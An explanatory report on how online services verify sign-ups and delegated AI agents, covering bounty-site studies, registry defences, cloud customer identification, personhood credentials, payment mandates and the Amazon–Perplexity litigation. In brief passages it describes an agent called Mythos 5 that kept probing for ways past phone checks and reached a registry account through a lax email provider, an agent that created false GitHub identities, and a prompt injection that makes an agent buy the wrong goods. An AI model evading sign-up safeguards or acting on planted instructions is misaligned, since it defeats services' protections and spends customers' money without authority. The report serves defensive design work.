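Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February and found that 99 (32.7%) had come through programming tools instead of the ordinary website. A person can use the same tools, so agents did not necessarily decide to post these listings. The site's labels would not have helped a worker tell whether an agent or a person was responsible, since 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human".

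The researchers found stronger signs of autonomy in a few listings, including small tasks posted by an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant. They could not rule out that a person was behind these either. They attribute the clear abuse to human operators who used the site to automate that abuse.

Few of the listings led to a recorded hire. The 303 listings offered places for 12,049 workers, and requesters had filled 295, or 2.4%. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4% of listings were wholly or partly filled, but they seem to have divided the number of places filled by the number of listings. Their table shows more than half of the listings still open.

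The researchers classed eight listings as credential and account fraud, with a median offer of $13 per worker, and four as asking the worker to pose as someone else, at a median of $60 an hour. The $13 offer is 50 times the average US price of a phone code, so hiring a person may be a much more expensive way to open accounts in bulk, though it would still be affordable for a single account. However, these are advertised prices from a dozen listings, and nobody has shown that workers took the jobs or passed a document or face check while doing them.

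A larger study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), analysed 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Trained coders found that 30.9% asked for evidence identifying the worker, and 24.4% required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an account on another service. The coders did not record whether these requirements were the task itself or a way to prove that the worker had done it, so the percentages do not measure how often people were hired to pass identity checks for agents. A request to post a review from a personal account would also count.

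Only 72 of the 779 listings labelled the requester as an agent or bot, and those 72 came from 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the listings. YeckehZaare studied what listings asked for, not completed work, so the 30.9% does not measure how often workers handed over identity evidence.

Neither study documents an agent hiring someone to pass a document or face check. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because an operator could arrange it privately or ask a friend. The marketplaces could still make public recruitment harder by screening listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm, although they tested the rules on the same listings they used to develop them.

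## Choosing the checks and where to place them

No sign-up check reliably keeps out an agent that has a few dollars and a willing person to help it. A service can still make particular harms harder, but a check that suits one harm may do nothing about another. A service can make the choice in five steps:

1. State the harm, in terms of what someone would do with the account.
2. Work out whether the harm takes one account or thousands.
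3. List the other accounts that the sign-up relies on, and find out how hard those are to open.
4. Choose a check, and decide whether it belongs at sign-up or at the harmful action.
5. Measure how many honest users the check turns away, and who they are.

### The harm and the number of accounts

"Keeping out bots" is too vague an aim for the first step, because it covers harms that need different checks. The table gives examples.

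| Harm | Accounts needed | Check to consider | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising spam | Thousands | A cost per account, with a limit on accounts per phone number | Sign-up |
| Rigged poll | Hundreds or more | One account per person | Before the vote counts |
| Malicious software package | One | Review, or a delay before others install it | Publication |
| Unpaid bills | One | Proof of who will pay | Before the service gives credit |
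| Renting computers for an attack | One | Customer identification, with a spending limit that rises slowly | Purchase |

A service that faces both spam and malicious packages probably needs two checks in different places, because a cost per account does little to stop someone who needs only one account to publish a malicious package.

### The accounts a sign-up relies on

For the third step, the service lists every outside provider it accepts, including email providers, phone operators, card issuers and any company whose login it uses. A longer list gives an agent more providers to choose from.

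Suppose an agent needs an account at any one of n interchangeable providers, and each independently stops it with probability q. The agent gets an account somewhere with probability 1 − qⁿ. With 20 email providers that each stop it 95% of the time, the agent succeeds 64% of the time. If each stops it 99% of the time, it succeeds 18% of the time. To limit the agent's chance of success to 5%, every provider would need to stop it about 99.7% of the time.

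This calculation assumes that the results are independent, so that an agent that fails at one provider is no less likely to pass at the next. But an agent with no money fails every paid phone check for the same reason. If all 20 providers require a paid number and only 5% of agents can pay, then 5% of agents get through, and having 20 providers to try doesn't help the rest. The Mythos 5 agent's repeated failures at phone checks were of this kind.

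The calculation also assumes that all the providers are equally strict. Suppose instead that 19 of the 20 always stop the agent and the last never does. The average block rate is still 95%, but an agent that tries them all will always get through. Mythos 5 reached its registry account in a similar way, through one email provider that didn't require a phone number.

An email provider that adds a phone check therefore protects itself, but does little for a registry that also accepts addresses from the provider's competitors. The registry has to stop accepting addresses from the lax providers. In June 2024 PyPI banned new registrations from Outlook and Hotmail addresses after a campaign of more than 160 projects had used them. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) explained that Microsoft's email service was worse than other large providers at preventing automated sign-ups. The ban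 also turned away honest Outlook users. PyPI lifted the ban more than two years later, when it improved its checks on the reputation of each email address.

A registry could accept addresses from only a few email providers, but this would exclude people who run email on their own domain. The Rust language's registry, crates.io, accepts only GitHub logins. According to Rust Blog's *crates.io development update* (2026), its developers are separating its accounts from GitHub so that they can eventually accept other logins. Each login provider they add will give an agent another way to get an account. But relying on GitHub alone does not guarantee that agents are kept out, since the agent in AISI's exercise created several false identities there.

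Someone else can also gain control of a user's email address after sign-up. If the address's domain expires, another person can buy it, receive the user's messages and reset the user's password. PyPI (2025) now checks daily for expiring domains and stops treating addresses on them as verified, so it will not send password resets to those addresses. The check does not detect when an owner transfers a domain to someone else before it expires.

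### Signals in a phone number or payment

Besides checking the code sent to a phone number, a service can often find out whether the number comes from a mobile operator or an internet phone provider. The service's own records show how many accounts the number has already verified and whether many similar sign-ups arrived close together. Similarly, the service can often tell whether a payment card is prepaid and how many accounts share it.

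Monitoring the speed of signups could have helped PyPI detect the 2025 spam campaign against it sooner. PyPI reports that the spammers opened 207 accounts in four hours on 24 June, about one every 70 seconds. Its administrators first heard of the campaign on 8 July, from a user. A count of new accounts per email domain might have revealed it two weeks earlier.

A single signal is often a poor reason to refuse someone. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sign-ups are abusive, and 60% of abusive sign-ups and 4% of honest ones use internet phone numbers. Refusing those numbers would block 120 abusive sign-ups and 392 honest ones, or more than three honest sign-ups for each abusive one.

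Suppose also that half of the abusive sign-ups and 1% of the honest ones arrive in a burst. If the two signals are independent within each group, 60 abusive sign-ups and about 4 honest ones show both. The service could reasonably refuse or delay sign-ups with both signals and ask for one more step from those with only one. The true number of honest users with both signals is probably higher, because a company with internet phones might register 40 employees in an afternoon.

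These signals mostly reveal bulk sign-ups, not an agent that opens one account with its operator's own phone and card.

### Checks at the risky action

A service knows least about its users when they sign up. If it waits to check them until they try to do something risky, it can know more about them, and the check also applies to anyone who bought, borrowed or stole an account. Fewer people face the check, so fewer are wrongly rejected. If 100,000 honest people join a package registry and 2,000 of them ever publish a package, a check that wrongly rejects 2% of people would turn away 2,000 at sign-up but only 40 at publication.

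Waiting periods are the simplest check of this kind, but a patient attacker loses little by waiting. In the 2025 campaign, the spammers had opened 47 accounts by 11 June and published nothing until 26 June, so a 14-day wait would not have delayed those accounts. It would have held back the other 207 until 8 July, by which time the campaign had in fact published almost 1,500 projects. A wait is more useful if someone examines new accounts in the meantime.

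A limit on what new accounts can do reduces the damage from each one, but it can affect an honest user more than a spammer with many accounts. In *Request*, a post on the Python community's forum, the developer pace asked PyPI to raise its limit on new projects, which had stopped a release of 23 related packages at the fourth. By then the block had lasted more than 12 hours, and pace eventually published the packages by hand over a few days. The 2025 spammers, by contrast, averaged only about six projects per account.

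The most extreme limit is to block everyone, as PyPI did when it suspended the creation of all new accounts and projects during a malware campaign in March 2024. The notices about the suspension in Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024) are almost 11 hours apart.

### How package registries combine these checks

Registries need checks at publication because they let strangers publish software that other people's computers install automatically. PyPI uses CAPTCHAs, verified email addresses and two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof such as a code from an app. None of these identifies the user. An agent with an account can publish a package without anyone reviewing it first, so PyPI relies heavily on removing malware afterwards. In 2025, PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within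 four hours and 92% within a day.

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets projects require a maintainer to approve each new version with 2FA before anyone can install it, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). This should stop someone who has stolen a publishing token but not the second factor. It does not stop an agent that opened the account itself, because the agent is then the maintainer and can approve its own package. According to *Staged publishing*, a new package also gets a public placeholder before approval, so the agent can occupy the name even before it approves the package.

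PyPI also now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that the rule prevents an attacker with a stolen token from adding malicious files to a version that people already trust. PyPI knew of no such attack, but it estimated how much the rule would affect honest users. According to Help Net Security's *PyPI hardens package security with new upload restrictions* (2026), only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had added files for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old.

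An attack in November 2026 got past both this rule and the limits on new accounts. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that attackers published malicious new versions of an established Microsoft package. They did not add files to an old version, so the 14-day rule did not apply. PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes. A second appeared two minutes later and lasted about eight minutes. TechRadar estimates that people may have downloaded the two versions around 150 times.

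People who install packages can also wait before using a new release. GitHub's Dependabot, which updates the packages a project uses, now waits three days by default, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks*. Three days would have been long enough in the Microsoft attack, and in the Mythos 5 run, where PyPI removed the package within an hour. The delay works because security companies scan new releases without waiting, and malware would take longer to find if they waited too.

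### Customer identification in cloud computing

An agent needs computers to run many copies of itself, so cloud providers have a reason to check large purchases. A provider could let a new customer rent one small server with a card and ask for identification before raising the spending limit.

The US government proposed a broader duty in January 2024 but does not appear to have enacted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US companies that rent out servers, storage and networking to identify their foreign customers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), these companies would have had to adopt KYC procedures and report certain foreign transactions connected with training AI models. AGORA's policy database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy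 from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

A narrower rule on exports of advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. Nvidia's H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

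Suppliers must ask whether the data centre has such customers. If it cannot or will not answer, they should treat this as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that suppliers may also need to know about the customers' own customers, because the rule covers computing that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary. This is a considerable change from the Bureau's earlier advice, described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity.

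The new rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it does little to identify agents or the people who run them. A server with eight H100 chips is about 1% of the threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that a bill on the same gap, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House but has waited in the Senate for more than ten months. For an ordinary rental, an agent faces only the checks the provider chooses to make.

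Some critics oppose a general duty to identify customers. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts KYC checks in limited cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems. It argues that broader duties would put private data at risk, discourage speech and drive legitimate researchers away from cybersecurity. It recommends that governments first try higher penalties, better enforcement and better security.

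Higher penalties deter operators only if investigators can find those operators, and customer records help with that. Cato's objection about scope is stronger, because regulators would struggle to separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work. A duty that applies once a customer uses a certain amount of computing avoids this problem, because the provider can measure that amount without asking what the computing is for.

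### Who the checks turn away

Every check excludes some honest people, such as those who share a phone with their family, have no bank account or hold an expired passport. Offering a choice of checks helps, but often less than expected. If 5% of people lack a phone, 5% lack a card and 5% lack a document, the share who lack all three is one in 8,000 if the three are independent, but one in 20 if the same 5% lack all three. The real figure is probably in between, because someone without documents may also be unable to open a bank account or register a SIM card.

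Checks also reduce anonymity, even when other users see only a nickname. People often keep the same phone number for years, so anyone who obtains two services' records can match their accounts. Storing passports and face images adds another risk, because users can't change their face after a leak as they would a password. The service can reduce this risk by keeping only the result and date of the check, but then it has no name to give investigators. Banks cannot do this, because the law requires them to keep records.

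Someone without a phone usually just leaves, so a service will not learn whom it excludes by counting completed sign-ups. Where the law allows, it could exempt a small random group from the check and compare the results. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 exempt applicants finish signing up, and 120 of those turn out to be abusive. If 9,000 of 10,000 applicants who face the check finish, and 70 of those are abusive, the check has turned away 450 honest people and 50 abusive ones, or nine honest users for each abuser.

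Small trials can be misleading. With 1,000 applicants in each group, there would be 12 abusive accounts in one and 7 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The service also needs to prevent applicants from trying again until they land in the exempt group. Breaking down the results by country and device would show whether the losses fall mainly on particular users.

### Personhood credentials

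None of the usual checks works well for a service that wants one account per person but does not need names. *Personhood Credentials*, by Adler and colleagues, proposes an alternative in which an issuer, such as a government office, confirms that an applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. The issuer could rely on an existing identity document or a biometric scan. The person's device then holds a secret that carries the issuer's digital signature.

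When the person joins a service, the device proves that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. It also calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the service's name. The same credential always gives the same pseudonym at that service, so the service can refuse a second account or enforce a ban. The pseudonym is different at other services, so services cannot use the credential to match their users. The issuer cannot see where anyone uses it. Two services can still easily match a person who gives both the same email address.

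Critics worry that a single issuer could exclude someone from every service at once, and that a dishonest one could create credentials for people who do not exist. Supporters reply that services could choose among several audited issuers. But someone could then get a credential from each, so a service that accepts five issuers may have to allow five accounts per person. That is still a useful limit on spam, but the extra accounts could decide a close vote. Agents and their operators would also look for the least careful issuer, as they do with email providers.

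A violent partner or an employer could also force someone to enrol and hand over the device. If the issuer can cancel and replace the credential, the victim could regain control, but only if they can contact the issuer safely. Services could also make enrolment compulsory in practice. They can avoid this by offering another way to sign up, but agents would then use it.

People may also willingly lend or sell their credentials to agents. The credential cannot prevent this, and a single borrowed one would still be affordable, but doing this on a large scale would be hard because 10,000 accounts would require 10,000 people. Paying them $13 each, the median offer in the few account-fraud listings that Mehta and Deshkumar found, would cost $130,000, compared with about $2,900 for 10,000 US phone codes.

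World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already offers a credential of this kind. The most secure version of its World ID requires an iris scan, which World uses to confirm that each holder is a different person. In March 2026 Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people register AI agents under their World ID. According to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*, websites that use the x402 payment protocol can ask for proof that a unique person is behind an agent, with or instead of a small payment.

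World argues that websites need to know that a unique person is behind an agent. World's example, reported in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, is Moltbook, a social network for agents where a few people used large numbers of agents to promote crypto tokens and distort engagement figures. A site that recognised the person behind each agent could set one limit for all of that person's agents.

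AgentKit is designed to let people lend a credential to an agent. The website's operator knows that a unique person authorised the agent, but can no longer assume that a person is present. This is enough for a shop that wants to limit each customer to two tickets, but a forum meant for people would have to refuse credentials lent to agents.

World has since turned to banks. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and agent verification. A bank must still know its customer's name, so it could use an anonymous credential only in addition to its KYC check.

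## Letting in agents that act for a known person

A phone code or CAPTCHA that stops a spammer's agent can also stop one that a customer has sent to book a table or pay a bill. The customer could pass the check in seconds, but may have left the agent to work alone. Companies that sell these agents deal with this mainly by having the agent pause and return the task to the customer.

### Where agents hand back to the user

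OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that ChatGPT operates on a remote computer for paying subscribers. The agent pauses at sign-in pages so the user can enter a username, a password and any security code. The username and password go through a separate form straight to the remote browser, so the model does not see them. The agent also asks the user to confirm before it makes a booking or payment, and asks the user to take over if it gets stuck.

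Google's agent in the Chrome browser stops at similar points. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It can sign in with saved passwords if the user permits it, but Google warns that when the browser runs remotely, a task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. 9to5Google (2026) reported in January that users had to press the buy button themselves.

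OpenAI trained its Operator agent to have the user take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, according to *Introducing Operator*. Android Authority tried Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, on a grocery order. The agent filled the basket within four minutes, then returned control to the user at the checkout for a CAPTCHA, a login and the payment details.

In each case a person still passes the check, so the check keeps most of its value. But the agent stops because its maker designed it to, not because the website has recognised it as an agent. The Mythos 5 agent was not designed to stop and kept looking for ways past the phone check. The customer's presence at one sign-in is also weak evidence that they are present on later visits, because OpenAI keeps the session open until it expires and the agent can return alone.

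Neither OpenAI nor Google states in its help pages how often a handover ends a task. OpenAI says only that some websites block its browser and that some steps may need the user. Its help page for the now-retired ChatGPT agent warned that the agent could not always resume after the user took over. Android Authority's order shows where one agent stopped, but not how many customers would have given up there.

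A service could measure the loss itself. Suppose 1,000 orders from agents reach a phone check and 700 are completed, compared with 900 of 1,000 orders from people. If the customers are otherwise alike, the service loses about 200 orders per 1,000 because of the handover. The service can make this comparison only for agents that identify themselves, and most sign-up forms give them no way to do so.

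### How a delegated credential works

A delegated credential is digital proof that an agent acts for an identified person or firm, within stated limits. It lets customers prove their identity once, in advance, instead of stopping to do so during every task.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a design that extends two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another, as when a calendar reads flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is, and many websites use it to let people log in with a Google account. The design works in five steps:

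1. The customer signs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about the customer.
2. The customer registers the agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. The customer signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can find out whether the customer has revoked it.
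4. The agent presents the tokens to a service.
5. The service checks the signatures, compares the request with the limits and confirms that the permission is still valid. If any of these checks fails, it refuses the request.

The signatures prevent the agent from giving itself more authority. If the agent changed a limit from $50 to $500, it would invalidate the customer's signature, and it doesn't have the secret key needed to sign again.

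How much the service learns about the customer depends on the first step. South and colleagues would let the customer's identity rest on anything from an email account to a stronger digital identity. The service therefore also relies on the identity provider's checks, and if the provider accepts an email account that anyone can open, valid signatures may still not identify anyone.

Writing the limits on an agent is harder than signing them. Ordinary software can stop an agent from reading a particular folder, but it cannot easily enforce an instruction like "book something sensible". South and colleagues recommend that a language model translate the customer's instructions into precise rules about which resources the agent may use, and that the customer approve them. They acknowledge that an attacker could trick the model into writing rules that are too broad, and that customers may miss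 errors in a long list. Asking the customer about each doubtful action avoids some of these problems, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

A signed limit could also matter in a legal dispute. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be bound by what their representative does if others reasonably believed the representative had permission. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents. A shop that can look up the exact limit will find it harder to argue that an order beyond it seemed authorised.

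### The payment schemes

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this idea to shopping. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the customer's permission into two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy particular goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. One of these companies is the credential provider, which holds the customer's payment details and releases them for a purchase.

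If the customer is present, they approve the final basket and the payment. If not, they sign "open" mandates in advance that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific basket. The customer must give approval on a screen controlled by ordinary software, not by a language model. This is because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so customers should not have to rely on the agent's description of what they are signing.

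Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals more with whether the shop can recognise the agent. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that Visa vets each agent and gives those it approves a key for signing their requests to the shop. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the shop reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks it with the agent's public key. This shows that the request came from that agent and that nobody altered it on the way.

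| | AP2, customer present | AP2, customer absent | Visa's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is identified | The customer, directly or through a trusted agent provider | The same, and the agent by its key | The agent, with data that helps the shop recognise the customer |
| What the customer signs | The final basket and payment | Limits on a later basket and payment | Nothing in the shop's check of the agent, which signs the request itself |
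| What the shop sees | Approval of this basket | The agent's approval of this basket and the relevant limits | The agent's purpose, customer data and payment information |
| Who bears a disputed charge | Left to the payment network | Left to the payment network | Depends on the card's dispute rules, not on the agent's signature |

AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide who is liable, but it leaves resolving disputes outside its scope. If a customer denies ordering a $400 coat, the mandates and receipts can show what the customer approved and what the shop agreed to sell. They do not determine who should pay if the agent stayed within its limits but chose a coat the customer hates.

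Visa's signature is weaker evidence on this point because it identifies the agent that placed the order, not what the customer asked for. The card issuer also needs to know that an agent was involved. PayPal, describing an earlier version of AP2, says issuers can see from the Payment Mandate that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

Mastercard has its own agent programme and also supports AP2. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* lists it among more than 60 firms that backed the protocol at its launch, along with American Express and PayPal. AP2 has no rule on liability, so a shop cannot tell from this support who would pay for a disputed Mastercard charge.

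The standards are still changing. PayPal described a version of AP2 that had separate mandates for a shopping basket and for a customer's advance instructions. Version 0.2 replaces these with closed and open forms of the Checkout and Payment Mandates, but does not yet cover an agent that passes its permission to another agent. Visa built its protocol on an existing standard for signing web requests. Electronic Payments International reports that Visa is working with Coinbase to make the protocol compatible with x402, the standard for paying per request.

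### A purchase within the limit and one beyond it

According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, an open Payment Mandate can include a budget, permitted sellers, dates and a maximum number of repeat purchases. For example, an office manager who wants an agent to keep the kitchen stocked with coffee in January could permit up to two orders from one shop, with a total budget of $100.

1. The agent drafts the mandates. The manager reads the limits on a trusted screen and signs. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
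2. The agent fills a basket costing $62. The shop signs a record of the goods and the price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket and sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, together with the manager's open one. The provider checks the signatures, the seller, the date and the amount, then releases payment details for this purchase.
4. The shop confirms that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket it signed, takes the payment and issues a receipt. The manager has $38 left in the budget.
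5. Two weeks later the agent tries to buy more coffee for $45. This would bring the total to $107, so the provider refuses and returns a receipt explaining the error. The agent can choose a smaller bag or ask the manager for a new mandate.

The refusal depends on the provider keeping a running total. The shop might know about both orders, but if the manager had permitted several shops, each would see only its own orders. If the manager had instead set a maximum of $100 per order, both purchases would have gone through.

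For one-off purchases, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected. This stops a well-behaved agent from buying two coats with permission for one. But the rule relies on the agent, the least trusted participant in the protocol, to comply, so the provider should also keep a record of the mandates it has accepted.

### Whether credentials help to exclude other agents

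Visa's *From bot to buyer* claims that the company's protocol helps shops tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. A valid signature shows that Visa approved the agent, but a visitor without one could be a person, a legitimate agent whose developer has not joined the scheme, or a malicious agent imitating a person.

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 visits: 9,000 from people, 900 from honest agents and 100 from abusive agents that pose as people. If 600 of the honest agents carry credentials, the shop can recognise them, but this hardly helps it find the abusive ones. All 100 are still among the other 9,400 visits, where their share is 1.06% instead of 1%.

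The benefit comes when the shop also uses software to detect automated visitors. Suppose the software catches 80% of agents, honest or abusive. If the shop blocks everything it catches, it stops 80 abusive agents but also 720 honest ones. If it exempts agents with credentials, it still stops 80 abusive agents but only 240 honest ones. Credentials therefore let the shop block strictly while turning away fewer honest agents, though they don't make abusive agents easier to detect. This calculation assumes that no abusive agent obtains a credential.

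A service can be stricter on pages meant only for agents, where it could refuse every request that lacks a credential. South and colleagues suggest that websites direct agents to such pages through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may use. But agents follow robots.txt voluntarily, and one without a credential can go to the ordinary pages and fill in the forms as a person would.

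The requirement works better when nobody can complete the action without a credential. If a bank released payment details only in response to a valid mandate, an agent without one could not use that account. However, most shops want to keep selling to people who type in a card number, and an agent with a card number can do the same. To stop such agents by requiring a credential, a shop would have to turn those people away too.

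### Stolen permissions and the power of issuers

A thief who copies an open AP2 mandate cannot use it without the agent's secret key. A thief with both can spend up to the mandate's limit at the permitted shops. An attacker may not need to steal either one if hidden instructions on a web page can make the agent buy the wrong goods. The mandate would still be valid, because it proves only that the agent had permission.

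Narrow limits reduce the damage in both cases. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent has had enough time for its task. A mandate that expires tonight and allows at most $100 of spending at one shop is much safer than a signed-in browser session, which may let an agent do almost anything the customer can do on the site. OpenAI's agent is designed to ask before it pays, but the shop cannot see or enforce that rule.

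A customer who notices a theft can revoke the permission, but this works only if services check for revocations. If a shop updates its list of revoked permissions once an hour, a thief can keep spending for up to an hour after the customer revokes. The shop could instead check with the identity provider at every visit, but the provider would then learn where the customer's agent goes. South and colleagues warn that providers could use such records to build detailed profiles of their users. They suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the customer, or using credentials that a service can verify without contacting a central provider. The second option makes revocation harder to manage.

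Issuers would also gain power over which agents can operate. If most shops accepted only agents approved by Visa, a developer whom Visa rejected would lose access to most shops, even if many customers wanted the product. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer might find the vetting too slow or expensive. AP2 allows shops to rely on lists of trusted agent providers, which gives similar power to whoever maintains the lists. Shops could accept several issuers, but developers of unwanted agents would then apply to the least careful one, a problem that personhood credentials share.

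### When a service refuses its customer's agent

A delegated credential shows that the customer has agreed to the agent's actions, but the service may not have agreed to them. The main court case on this point began in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser. Comet's agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they do not look at advertisements.

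In March 2026 a federal judge found that Perplexity had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, by entering customers' accounts without Amazon's authorisation. She ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order never took effect because of the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the court considered the agent "a tool, not a person". The court reasoned that the customer was therefore accessing Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity had probably not broken the Act. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users of agents criminally liable.

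The ruling relied partly on Comet sending information from the screen through the customer's own device, according to Ballard Spahr. A court might treat the remote browsers from OpenAI and Google differently because they run on other computers. The judges also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the customers instead. In his view, services need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, but if every website can set binding conditions, people may break them without knowing.

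The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon turned to contract law. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The evening before, it had begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaching terms they had agreed to.

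Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. A delegated credential could resolve both complaints, because the agent would identify itself and would not need the customer's password. But proof of the customer's identity would not address Amazon's other concerns. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and it believes that a shop should be free to decide whether to deal with agents at all.

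On 1 December a judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended case but let its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims.
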